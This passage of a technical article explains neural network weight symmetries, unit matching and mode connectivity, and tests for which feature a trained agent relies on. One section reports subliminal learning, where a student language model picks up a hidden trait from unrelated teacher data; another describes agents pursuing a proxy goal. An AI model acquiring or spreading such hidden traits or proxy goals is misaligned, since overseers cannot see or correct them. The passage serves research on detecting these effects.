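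The freedom grows with the number of units. Suppose a researcher picks *P* test inputs and any reference table, perhaps from another network or a brain recording. If *P* is at most one more than the number of values in each input, then for almost any choice of inputs, networks with the desired function can have tables whose correlation with the reference is arbitrarily close to 1 or to −1. These networks need at most P(P − 1)/2 − 1 units beyond the minimum for the function, which is 4,949 extra units for 100 photographs.

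Theiss and colleagues built these extreme cases by hand. The proofs show that such cases are possible, but not how close ordinary training comes to them.

### When small weights restore the link

The link between function and activity returns in the networks Theiss and colleagues consider, which have the smallest sum of squared weights among all equivalent networks of a given width. Rescaling keeps the product of the lengths of a unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors fixed, and for a fixed product the sum of squares is smallest when the two lengths are equal. Cancelling units add to the sum without contributing to the function, so a minimal network has none.

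In the running example, the sum of squares is 61.41 for network A and 3 for network D. Most of network A's sum comes from two large outgoing weights that partly cancel. The minimum for this function is 2, reached by a single colour unit with incoming and outgoing weights of 1. In general, the minimum is twice the sum of the absolute values of the totals β. At that minimum, the auxiliary part of the activity table is zero, and each essential crease contributes to the table in proportion to its β, which also determines its contribution to the output.

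Two conditions must hold for the table to be unique. First, the layer must be wide enough for units on the essential creases to supply the whole remainder *r* without cancelling units. Second, there must be only one way to divide each crease's total between units facing one way and units facing the other. For ReLU networks, a sufficient condition for the second is that the matrices formed from each β and its crease's direction are linearly independent. All six XOR types meet both conditions, so the minimal networks of each type share one table at every width of two or more units.

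Weight decay, a common training option that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, pushes networks towards this minimum. A particular run still may not reach it, and a network trained without weight decay may stay far from it.

### Which changes stay harmless when training resumes

Relabelling has no effect on later training. Let P be the matrix that reorders the weights θ, and L any loss that depends only on the network's outputs. Since L(Pθ) = L(θ) for all θ, the chain rule gives Pᵀ∇L(Pθ) = ∇L(θ). A reordering matrix satisfies PᵀP = I, so ∇L(Pθ) = P∇L(θ). One step of gradient descent from the relabelled network is then

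Pθ − η∇L(Pθ) = P(θ − η∇L(θ))

where η is the step size. The right-hand side is the relabelled version of what the original network becomes after the same step. The same holds for the next step and every one after it, so the two networks have matching futures on any task. Sign flips satisfy the same condition, so they are equally harmless.

The argument also holds for weight decay and for optimisers such as Adam. Adam adjusts each weight's step using that weight's past gradients, so the records of those gradients must be reordered along with the weights. The argument assumes that both copies train on the same examples in the same order, with exact arithmetic. On real hardware, reordering the units can change the rounding, so the two copies may slowly diverge, much as two runs from the same seed can.

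Unlike relabelling hidden units, rescaling them affects later training. If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights by α and divide its outgoing weight by α, the gradient for the incoming weights is divided by α and the gradient for the outgoing weight is multiplied by α. To match the original network's training, the incoming gradient would instead have to be multiplied by α and the outgoing gradient divided by α.

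A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Take a network with one colour unit and one shape unit:

f(*c*, *s*) = v₁ · max(0, a*c*) + v₂ · max(0, b*s*)

All four weights start at 0.1, and the network is trained to output 1 on yellow lines. By symmetry, the trained network gives half a point for colour and half for shape. Rescaling the shape unit before training, so that b = 1 and v₂ = 0.01, leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. But the strength of a feature, meaning the product of its two weights, grows at a rate proportional to the sum of their squares. At the start that sum is 0.02 for colour and 1.0001 for shape, so shape grows 50 times as fast. With very small steps and the squared loss, the trained network gives 0.96 points for shape and 0.04 for colour. Rescaling the colour unit instead gives the reverse.

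Two networks that behave identically can therefore acquire opposite preferences from the same further training. Larger steps or a different optimiser would change the figures but would not generally remove the effect. Grigsby and colleagues cite several optimisers that others designed to ignore rescaling, and "teleportation" methods that use symmetries to make gradient descent more efficient.

Added units can affect later training even more. Suppose a red line becomes worth one point and training resumes from networks A and D, which so far compute the same function. Both of A's units ignore shape, so a red line gives each of them a sum of exactly zero. Software usually treats a ReLU unit as switched off at zero, so none of A's weights receives a gradient and A never learns the new rule. D has a shape unit that responds to the red line but has an outgoing weight of zero. That weight receives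 a gradient of −2, and one step of size 0.1 raises it to 0.2, so D can learn the new rule even though the shape unit previously had no effect on its output.

Duplication also changes the pace of learning, because each copy receives its own updates.

### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning shows how much a shared starting point can matter. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the set-up, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers give a language model, the teacher, a trait, such as a preference for cats. The teacher then generates data unrelated to the trait, such as continuations of number sequences. A second model, the student, trains on this data and acquires the trait.

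Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) reproduced this in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available language model. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model chose the cat in 3.1% of answers. The rate was 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher, and 91.1% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher biased towards cats.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues used a much smaller network that classifies handwritten digits. It has ten class outputs, plus extra outputs that play no part in the task. They trained the teacher to classify digits, then trained the student to reproduce the teacher's extra outputs on random noise, without any digits or labels. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher classified 75.16% of digits correctly, compared with 9.52% for one with different starting weights, which is about the same as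 guessing.

A simplified version of their derivation explains the difference. Let both networks start at θ₀, and let the teacher take one small step on the digit task, to θ₀ + d. Let J be the matrix that records how each weight affects the extra outputs on the noise. The teacher's extra outputs have then changed by about Jd. When the student takes a step to reproduce them, its weights change by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

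d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²

which can never be negative. The student therefore moves in a direction that agrees with the teacher's, or at worst is neutral, and since the teacher moved to reduce its loss on digits, the student's loss on digits tends to fall too. Over many steps the agreement is noisy, but Li and colleagues measured a consistently positive value for the student with the shared start and almost none for the other.

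The student has to begin at the teacher's starting point, θ₀, or, in theory, at a relabelled copy of it. The copy may be very far from the teacher in raw weights, but it gives the same outputs as θ₀, including the extra ones, so the student's loss is the same at corresponding points. By the argument for relabelling, the whole training run is then a relabelled copy of the successful run and should reach the same 75.16%. This is a mathematical deduction, not an experimental result. It isn't guaranteed for a rescaled start, because rescaling changes the gradients.

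A fresh random draw gives the hidden units new weights, and the chance that this only relabels the old units is practically zero. The two initialisations have the same statistics, but the extra outputs combine different hidden responses in each, so training the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs moves it in an unrelated direction.

Researchers disagree about how much of their starting weights the two networks must share. Chauhan and Shah, in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, also studied students that trained on noise. They conclude that a shared start works because it makes the output weights a common coordinate key for both networks. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) report that on the digit task the starting weights don't need to match closely if the output weights are compatible. Li and colleagues compared only a fully shared start with a different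 one, so their result does not rule this out. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that language models need a shared start, unless training on similar data happens to produce the same internal structures in both.

The most systematic test so far found that they do not need one. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave small Pythia and OLMo language models a preference for an animal, then trained students on number sequences from those models. They counted a run as a clear success if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did. The table shows the median gain among successful runs, in percentage points.

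| Teacher and student share | Pythia: successful runs | Pythia: gain | OLMo: successful runs | OLMo: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Training data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

"Training data" means the order of the data for Pythia and the body of text for OLMo. Even when the models shared neither starting weights nor training data, Tang and colleagues found that transfer succeeded far more often than chance. Sharing the starting weights helped considerably in Pythia, but in OLMo it helped no more than sharing the text did. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at modelling language, so these gains may not be typical of practical use.

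This may be partly because some of the signal does not depend on a model's internal details. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, preserving only how often each number appeared. Between 40% and 92% of the same-model transfer survived in Pythia, and between 5% and 36% in OLMo. Models that learned from similar text may associate the same numbers with the same animals, whatever their starting weights.

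Tang and colleagues also found that some Pythia models, published as having different starting weights, had not used different seeds to set those weights, so they had to retrain two models to make the comparison. Checking the raw weights can catch this kind of mistake. Networks with the same starting weights have identical numbers in their first saved versions, with every hidden unit in the same place, and independently drawn weights would never match this way.

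## Matching hidden units before comparing weights

Two networks trained from independent seeds have their hidden units in unrelated orders, so subtracting one network's weights from the other's compares units that don't correspond. Unit matching reorders one network's hidden units to correspond as closely as possible to the other's. This makes a relabelled copy recognizable as the same network, but it does not always distinguish networks that rely on different features.

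### The procedure

The first step is to normalize scales, because rescaling can make two ReLU units with the same role look different. In *Deep Networks on Toroids*, Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues do this layer by layer, starting from the inputs. They divide each hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by the length of its incoming weight vector, then multiply its outgoing weights by that length. Each hidden unit's incoming weight vector then has length 1. In a classifier, they also rescale the last layer as a whole, because multiplying all the class scores by one positive number does not change which is highest.

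The next step is to score how similar each unit in one network is to each unit in the other, then find the pairing that uses every unit exactly once and has the highest total score. This is an assignment problem, which standard methods such as the Hungarian algorithm solve without trying every possible pairing.

The scores can come from weights or from activations, and Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa tried both in *Git Re-Basin* (2022). Activation matching runs the two networks on the same inputs and pairs units that respond alike. It can match each layer separately. Weight matching pairs units with similar incoming and outgoing weights, and needs no data. It becomes much harder with several hidden layers, because reordering one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of the next. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best overall order is then NP-hard, so no efficient exact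 method is known. Their approximation matches one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. This usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

Neither kind of score is always better. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) found activation matching more robust overall. In their main experiments, weight matching worked as well as activation matching on wide, fully trained networks but failed on networks trained for fewer than about 80 passes through the training data.

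Two measurements remain once the units are matched. One is the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights. The other is the loss barrier, the rise in error met when moving in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, define it as

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over λ from 0 to 1 of [ L((1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂) − (1 − λ)L(θ₁) − λL(θ₂) ]

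The first term is the loss of the network a fraction λ of the way along the line. The other two subtract what the loss would be if it changed linearly from one end to the other. An older version subtracts the average of the two end losses instead, which gives a positive barrier whenever the end losses are unequal, even if the loss changes linearly between them. Entezari and colleagues found that the value at the midpoint, λ = ½, was almost exactly the maximum, so averaging the two sets of weights and testing the result is often enough.

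### Three small networks

Suppose an agent moves right when its network's output is positive and left when it is negative. The network receives two inputs: *s* is +1 if the yellow object is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and *t* gives the side of the line in the same way. In training the yellow object is the line, so *s* = *t*, and the right answer is *s*. Here are three networks with two ReLU units each. (The letters A and B now stand for new networks.)

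| Network | Unit 1: incoming weights, outgoing weight | Unit 2: incoming weights, outgoing weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0), 1 | (−1, 0), −1 | *s* |
| A′ | (−1, 0), −1 | (1, 0), 1 | *s* |
| B | (0, 1), 1 | (0, −1), −1 | *t* |

A's output is max(0, *s*) − max(0, −*s*), which equals *s*. A′ is A with its units swapped. B applies the same function to *t* instead of *s*, so it makes no errors in training, but it sends the agent towards the line when A would send it towards the yellow object.

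All the incoming weight vectors already have length 1, so normalising them changes nothing. A and A′ differ by 2 in each of four weights, so the distance between them is √(4 × 2²) = 4. A and B differ by 1 in each of four weights, so the distance between them is 2. By raw distance, B is therefore closer to A than A′ is, even though B has the opposite behaviour and A′ is a copy of A.

The barrier is misleading too. Halfway from A to A′, every weight is the average of a number and its negative, so the weights and the output are all zero and the squared error is 1. Halfway from A to B, the units have incoming weights (½, ½) and (−½, −½), and the output is (*s* + *t*)/2. In training *t* = *s*, so the output is *s* and the squared error is 0, as it is everywhere else on the line.

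To match the units, we score each pair by multiplying corresponding weights and adding the products. The squared distance between two of these networks is 8 minus twice the total score. Between A and A′, the original order scores −4 and the swapped order +4, so swapping reduces the distance from 4 to 0. Between A and B, the original order scores 2 and the swapped order −2, so we keep the original order. The table also includes B′, which is B with its units swapped, because networks trained from separate seeds can differ in both their unit order and their learned features.

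| Pair | Distance before matching | Barrier before matching | Distance after matching | Barrier after matching | Outputs when *s* ≠ *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A′ | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Same |
| A and B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Opposite |
| A and B′ | 3.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Opposite |

Matching has removed the false alarm about A′ and the barrier between A and B′, although A and B′ disagree whenever *s* ≠ *t*.

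Activation matching on the training inputs does even worse with B. The first units of A and B both respond with 1 when *s* = *t* = 1 and with 0 when *s* = *t* = −1, and the second units do the reverse, so the match is perfect. But which units correspond depends on the inputs used for matching. On inputs where *s* ≠ *t*, A's first unit responds exactly when B's second unit does, so activation matching would pair those two instead.

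Measuring the barrier on inputs where *s* ≠ *t* doesn't help either. If the right answer is still *s*, A has a squared error of 0 and B has 4. A fraction λ of the way from A to B, the error is 4λ², which never exceeds the linear interpolation between their errors, 4λ, so the barrier is zero. A and B do differ in their own errors, but measuring those requires no matching or averaging.

Each network on the line from A to B outputs (1 − λ)*s* + λ*t*, the weighted average of the outputs of A and B. The squared loss and the logarithmic loss applied to class scores are both convex, so the loss of an average is never more than the average of the losses. The barrier is therefore zero on any data whenever the networks on a line average the outputs of its two ends, however much those ends disagree.

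### Why distance says little about goals

Relabelling the hidden units of a large network can move its weights about as far as replacing it with an unrelated network. Suppose the weights vary around zero and different units have nearly uncorrelated weights. The squared distance between two weight vectors is the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their dot product. Randomly reordering the units brings the dot product with the original vector close to zero, so the distance between the two is about √2 times the vector's length. An independent network whose weight vector has the same length is about as far away. A large distance is therefore consistent with both an agent that behaves identically and one that has a different goal.

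A small distance doesn't show that two networks rely on the same features either. In the running example, training constrains only how the network responds when *s* and *t* are equal. If a unit's incoming weight on *s* falls and its weight on *t* rises by the same amount, its response to every training input stays the same, so the loss also stays the same and does not push the weights back. A network can therefore shift its reliance from the yellow object to the line without making an error in training. If the shift involves only a few weights, it adds little to a distance computed over all of them.

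Matching corrects only for relabelled hidden units. Any distance that remains between the weights of two networks doesn't necessarily mean that they compute different functions, because duplicate units or units that cancel each other out can also make the weights differ.

### Why relabelled networks cannot simply be averaged

The average of A and A′ fails because each of its units combines two units with opposite functions. In larger networks the functions are usually unrelated, so the signal fades instead of vanishing at once. Suppose two units' weighted sums have equal variance across inputs and a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is then (1 + ρ)/2 times that of either one. It is unchanged for units with the same function (ρ = 1) and halved for unrelated units (ρ = 0).

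*REPAIR* (2022) reports that in averaged networks, hidden units vary less across inputs as depth increases, until each unit in the deeper layers gives nearly the same response to every input. Matching reduces this loss of variation but does not necessarily remove it, because matched units are rarely perfectly correlated. After matching and averaging, the paper's method restores each unit's normal range of activity.

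### The conjecture that seeds agree up to relabelling

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that relabelling accounts for most of the barriers between networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Informally, the conjecture is that most of these networks can be relabelled so that no barrier remains between any two of them. The formal version requires the networks to be wide enough, meaning that each layer has enough units.

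They could not search all the relabellings, so their evidence was mostly indirect. They took a single trained network, relabelled it at random, and compared the barriers between the copies with those between separately trained networks. Across more than 3,000 networks, the two kinds of barrier were similar. The conjecture predicts this, but two barriers can have the same height for different reasons. Their proof covers only very wide networks with one hidden layer and random, untrained weights.

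*Git Re-Basin* provided direct evidence for the conjecture the following year. Matching completely removed the barrier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10 for very wide versions of ResNet-20, a standard image classifier. Ainsworth and colleagues did not find barrier-free connections at the standard width. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, matching cut the barrier by 67%. The paper also describes a small network with two solutions that no relabelling could connect, so if the conjecture holds, it is because of which solutions training tends to find.

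Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022), in *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, reached similar results independently. Activation matching removed the barrier in wide, fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. A barrier remained in narrow ones and in most of their convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. In the convolutional networks, the barrier grew when they trained with larger steps. They suggest that large steps lead these networks to solutions that differ by more than relabelling.

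These failures don't refute the conjecture. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that there are far too many relabellings to check them all, so a better one may always exist. The measured barrier is only an upper limit on the barrier that would remain under the best relabelling.

In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu developed some theory for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer that learn to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. They found that as width grows, the barrier after matching falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. A modest increase in width can therefore make matching look worse.

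### One relabelling per pair, or one for all

If all seeds found the same solution with the hidden units in a different order, we could put every network's units into one common order, and every pair of networks would then be connected. Sharma and colleagues call this strong connectivity. In weak connectivity, relabelling can connect each pair, but a network may need a different order for each partner. They argue that the existing evidence supported only weak connectivity.

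The formal conjecture is even stronger than the strong version. It requires one relabelling of a network, chosen without reference to any other network, that removes the barrier to every other network in the set while leaving those networks unchanged. Sharma and colleagues note that people often misquote the conjecture as the weak version.

To test the strong version, they trained three networks, matched two of them to the third, and measured the barrier between those two. The barrier was lower for wider networks, but still much higher than when they matched the two directly. Faulty matching may explain part of the difference. For now, someone with ten networks should match each of the 45 pairs directly rather than match every network to a single reference.

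They found better support for an intermediate version, in which one relabelling connects two whole training runs. They matched two image classifiers at the end of training, then applied the same relabelling to earlier saved versions. Without matching, the barrier between the trained networks was about 70 percentage points of classification error. With this relabelling, it was between 3 and 8 points throughout training. So the units matched at the end of training were already well matched much earlier.

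### When a low barrier does not mean a shared solution

In very wide networks, matching can be unnecessary. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, averaged the weights of separately trained networks without matching any units. For a ResNet-20 with 32 times the standard width, the average was 2.7 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the original networks, compared with 5.1 points less with weight matching. Randomly relabelling one network's units before averaging also did little harm.

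They explain this by showing that the two networks can operate side by side within the average. Let W₁ and W₂ be the two networks' weights into the next layer, and h₁ and h₂ their hidden activity. If the average's activity is (h₁ + h₂)/2, the next layer receives

½(W₁ + W₂) · ½(h₁ + h₂) = ¼(W₁h₁ + W₂h₂ + W₁h₂ + W₂h₁)

When each network's weights map the other's activity to zero, the last two terms vanish. If this holds at every layer, and the units respond linearly enough between the two networks, the averaged network outputs a scaled-down sum of their outputs and so predicts the same class as an ensemble of the two. The scaling lowers its confidence, which raises the loss, so Ito and colleagues multiply its output scores by a suitable constant before they measure the barrier.

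A four-unit version of the running example shows how this can happen. One network has A's two units in the first two places and zeros elsewhere, and the other has B's two units in the last two places and zeros elsewhere. Averaging the two networks halves every weight, so each pair of units contributes a quarter of its former output. The total is (*s* + *t*)/4, which equals *s*/2 in training, where *s* = *t*. Although the two networks have no active unit in common, the sign of the averaged network's output is always right, and doubling that output removes the error.

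*Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) uses this explanation to choose relabellings in a new way. Weight matching pairs similar units, whereas this method searches for an order in which each network's weights respond as little as possible to the other's activity. The table gives the test accuracy of the original networks and of their averages. The last column is for the version of the search that uses activations.

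| Task and network | Originals | Average, no matching | Average, weight matching | Average, units kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 97.6% | 93.4% | 97.6% | 97.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), fully connected | 87.9% | 72.5% | 82.9% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11, standard width | 86.7% | 60.9% | 80.4% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20, 16 times as wide | 91.9% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 92.0% |
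| CIFAR-100, VGG-11, twice as wide | 65.6% | 37.9% | 54.2% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20, 32 times as wide | 74.5% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 73.2% |

For VGG-11, another image classifier, weight matching left a gap of six points at the standard width, but another relabelling closed it, so the seeds' solutions were compatible. This is not evidence that the two networks contain the same units, because the relabelling worked by reducing interference between them. The conjecture requires only that some relabelling remove the barrier, so it could be true of networks that learned different features.

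Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai also merged networks trained on different tasks. They trained one network on digits and another on clothing, relabelled the hidden units of one, and added the two sets of weights. The merged network's class scores closely followed those of an ensemble. In another test, each of two networks was trained on only half of the CIFAR-10 classes. The merged ResNet-20 reached 83.3% accuracy, compared with 79.5% for the ensemble.

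A low barrier is better evidence of a shared solution when the matched units are alike. If their weights and responses are close, the averaged network works because it combines similar units; otherwise, it may be working as an ensemble. Even when the responses match closely, we know this only for the inputs tested, as A and B show.

Close matches also leave real differences between seeds. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, matched 50 pairs of ResNet-20s at 16 times the standard width, then moved each network a tenth of the way towards its partner. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving the same distance in a random direction brought no gain, and moving towards an unmatched partner slightly reduced accuracy. If the partner had been an exact relabelled copy, matching would have made the two networks identical, and the move would have changed nothing.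 At the standard width and at twice that width, large barriers remained after matching.

Curved paths are even weaker evidence. Without any matching, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, connected separately trained image generators, as well as models that link images with text. They moved one network a little towards the other, retrained it until its loss was low again, and repeated this many times. The retraining can bend the path around any barrier on the straight line, so such a path is little evidence that two networks work alike.

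### Transformers

Relabelling hidden units is not enough to match transformers, because their weights can also change in other ways without affecting their outputs. Layers in a transformer pass information through a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. In many designs, we can rotate this list and adjust every layer's weights to compensate. Two transformers could therefore compute the same function even if no relabelling of their units makes their weights match.

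Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, found that barriers can persist after relabelling alone. They then fitted one rotation for the whole residual stream, matched the units within each layer, and matched attention heads using the matrix products that determine what each head does. They also tried refining these changes through training to lower the loss along the line between the two networks. With these methods, they found the first straight lines with low or zero barriers between separately trained Vision Transformers, which process images, and between separately trained copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

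Some of their best results came from relaxing one-to-one matching so that a unit could correspond to a blend of several. This may change the network's function slightly, in which case a low barrier describes the modified network rather than the original.

Which weight changes preserve a transformer's function also depends on how it encodes word order. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) compares two common methods. The older one adds a position signal to the input, which leaves the symmetries of attention unchanged. The newer one, rotary encoding, inserts a position-dependent rotation between the two matrices used to compare words. An invertible matrix and its inverse, placed on either side of that rotation, cancel only if the matrix commutes with every such rotation. For a head of size 64, this reduces the function-preserving changes to those two matrices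 from 4,096 independent numbers to 64. A matching method that ignores this restriction can change the network's function. Tran and colleagues found that whether two transformers could be connected, and how reliably, depended strongly on the position encoding.

*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends weight matching to networks that send each input to a few of many specialised parts, called experts.

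### Networks with built-in asymmetry

Another approach is to design the network so that its units are not interchangeable. One method fixes a different subset of weights in each unit at random constants, and uses the same constants for every seed. If this leads each unit to take the same role in every run, the networks can be averaged without matching. In practice, only some of these designs make this possible.

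*Beyond Structural Symmetries* traces the difference to the inputs that the units receive. Suppose that unit 1 receives only pixel *p* and unit 2 only pixel *q*. The architecture does not make the two units interchangeable, but if *p* and *q* are equal in every image, either unit can produce the other's response with the same weight, and the seed still determines which unit takes which role. If *q* is always a tenth of *p*, unit 2 needs a weight ten times as large to produce the same response. Training tends to favour small weights, especially with weight decay, so unit 1 will usually take that role. The paper measures the smallest weights with which a unit can produce a given response on the inputs it receives. Roles become consistent across seeds when every reassignment would require clearly larger weights.

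Networks whose units have consistent roles can still use different features. A and B have corresponding units in the same places and average perfectly without matching, yet one follows the yellow object and the other follows the line. Built-in asymmetry would determine which feature a network uses only if it also made one of the two harder to read.

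## Building tests on which the candidate features disagree

In the running example, the agent that follows the yellow object and the agent that follows the line act differently only when the two objects are on different sides. The training data contains no such inputs, so researchers have to build them to learn which feature a trained network relies on.

### Why ordinary test accuracy misses the difference

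Researchers usually check a trained network by measuring its accuracy on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but was not used in training. If every line from that source is yellow, a network that follows colour and one that follows shape give the same answer to every held-out example, however many there are.

A test set does little to distinguish the two networks if colour and shape rarely disagree in it. If the two features imply different answers in a fraction δ of the examples, the networks' accuracies can differ by at most δ. When δ is 1 in 10,000, a held-out set of 1,000 examples has a 90% chance of containing no such disagreement.

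Training can miss the difference for the same reason. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) sort levels, such as individual mazes, by whether they can expose a proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every way of acting that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. It is distinguishing if some way of acting that is best for the proxy goal falls short on the intended goal by more than a chosen margin.

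Suppose total reward in a level always lies between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops once the agent's average reward is within ε of the best possible, training can stop at an agent that pursues the proxy whenever α ≤ ε.

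Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner of a maze. With a standard training method, the mouse kept heading for the corner until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In another task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough. So even if the training data contains some exceptions, the network may not have learned from them.

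### From a list of features to a set of tests

A disagreement set consists of test inputs on which the candidate features or rules call for different answers. The first step in building one is to list the features that could have earned full marks in training. For a yellow line, the obvious candidates are colour and shape. The next step is to vary each feature while holding the other fixed. Two colours and two shapes give four objects, which can be paired in six ways:

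| Objects in the maze | What differs | Choice by colour alone | Choice by shape alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem, red line | Both, in conflict | Yellow gem | Red line |
| Yellow line, yellow gem | Shape | No preference | Yellow line |
| Red line, red gem | Shape | No preference | Red line |
| Yellow line, red line | Colour | Yellow line | No preference |
| Yellow gem, red gem | Colour | Yellow gem | No preference |
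| Yellow line, red gem | Both, in agreement | Yellow line | Yellow line |

An agent offered the yellow gem and the red line has to choose between colour and shape. The pairs that differ in only one feature show whether the agent uses that feature, which matters because many agents use both. For example, an agent might choose the yellow gem over the red line and still prefer a yellow line to a yellow gem. The last pair checks the test itself, since any agent that learned the training task should choose the yellow line.

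Both objects need random positions, or location becomes another candidate feature, as it did for the agents that ran past the coin to the end of the level. Some levels also don't separate the candidates. If the cheese lies on the shortest route to the corner, a mouse heading for the corner reaches the cheese anyway.

### Giving each feature a fair chance

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line, then tested them with a yellow gem and a red line. The agents usually chose the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that the two objects were not equally visible in this test. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels and shrinks the picture to 64 × 64 before passing it to the agent, which made the line vanish about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. An agent whose input doesn't show the red line may well end up at the gem, whichever feature it relies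 on.

They therefore redrew the objects in pure colours and used only mazes of five by five squares. They also removed dead ends so that an agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. A training run took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, which let them train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

Tests on photographs have similar problems. A widely used benchmark from 2019 combines the shape of one object class with the surface texture of another, then records which class a network predicts. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that the texture samples often still contained recognisable shapes, and that the benchmark did not ensure the two cues were equally strong. In one image, an elephant's texture made the shape of a keyboard unrecognisable.

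When convolutional networks could answer with any class they knew, they correctly named the shape in 4% of images that paired one class's shape with another's texture, and the texture in 21%. Limiting the answers to a short list raised these figures to 20% and 30%, partly by crediting networks with cues that were not their first choice. Kim and colleagues built a replacement test from images that each carry one clear cue, and the same kinds of network scored 46% for shape and 63% for texture on it. Before putting any two features in conflict, researchers can take the same precaution by checking that the network can respond to each feature alone.

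### Two scores for each agent

In each of their main experiments, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in their seed and tested them on the same 1,000 held-out mazes. They scored each agent on preference, the share of mazes in which it reached a given object before the other, and competence, the average number of steps it took to reach either object. A typical trained agent took 4 steps, compared with 96 for an agent that moved at random.

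An agent can also cross an object by accident on its way to another. In a control test with a yellow line and an invisible object, the agent crossed the invisible object first in about 20% of mazes. A score of about 80% therefore counts as a full preference for one object, and about 20% as a full preference for the other. The accident rate depends on the size and layout of the mazes, so each new environment needs its own control.

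A score well above 80% suggests that the agent is avoiding the other object. Some agents trained on a red line avoided blue and green lines in this way, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents may have treated the lines as walls.

With 1,000 mazes, the standard error of one agent's preference score is at most 1.6 percentage points, so a score of 60% is very unlikely to come from an agent with no preference. This precision applies only to the agent tested. Estimating how much scores vary across seeds requires testing multiple agents trained from different seeds, and the precision of that estimate depends on the number of agents.

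A preference score means little without a measure of competence. An agent that wanders at random reaches each object first about half the time, and so does a competent agent with no preference. Kim and colleagues note a similar problem with ratios. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same ratio of shape to texture recognition as one that recognises 80% and 20%, although the first recognises very little of either.

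Competence scores also need careful interpretation. An agent that gets stuck in a minority of mazes can have a mean of 200 steps and a median of 4, although this was rare. When both objects were invisible, some agents still reached one of them in an average of 38 steps, so an agent can score somewhat better than random without detecting either object. Perfect competence may also be impossible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used some test mazes that had no solution, so they took the score of agents trained entirely on distinguishing mazes as the realistic maximum.

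### When colour against shape is really red against green

In the redesigned test, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Several had no preference but were still competent. This suggests that most agents had learned colour and none had clearly learned shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then gave the same agents a green line instead of a red one. Many now preferred the line, others still preferred the gem, and most remained competent. With a blue line, some agents lost competence. Colour and shape, as people would describe them, don't explain why the line's colour mattered so much, because the red and green lines have the same shape and neither is yellow.

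The explanation seems to lie in how the agent receives the picture, which is as three grids of numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue at each point. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either of these channels. On a black background, the objects appear in the two channels like this:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Line | Line |
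| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |

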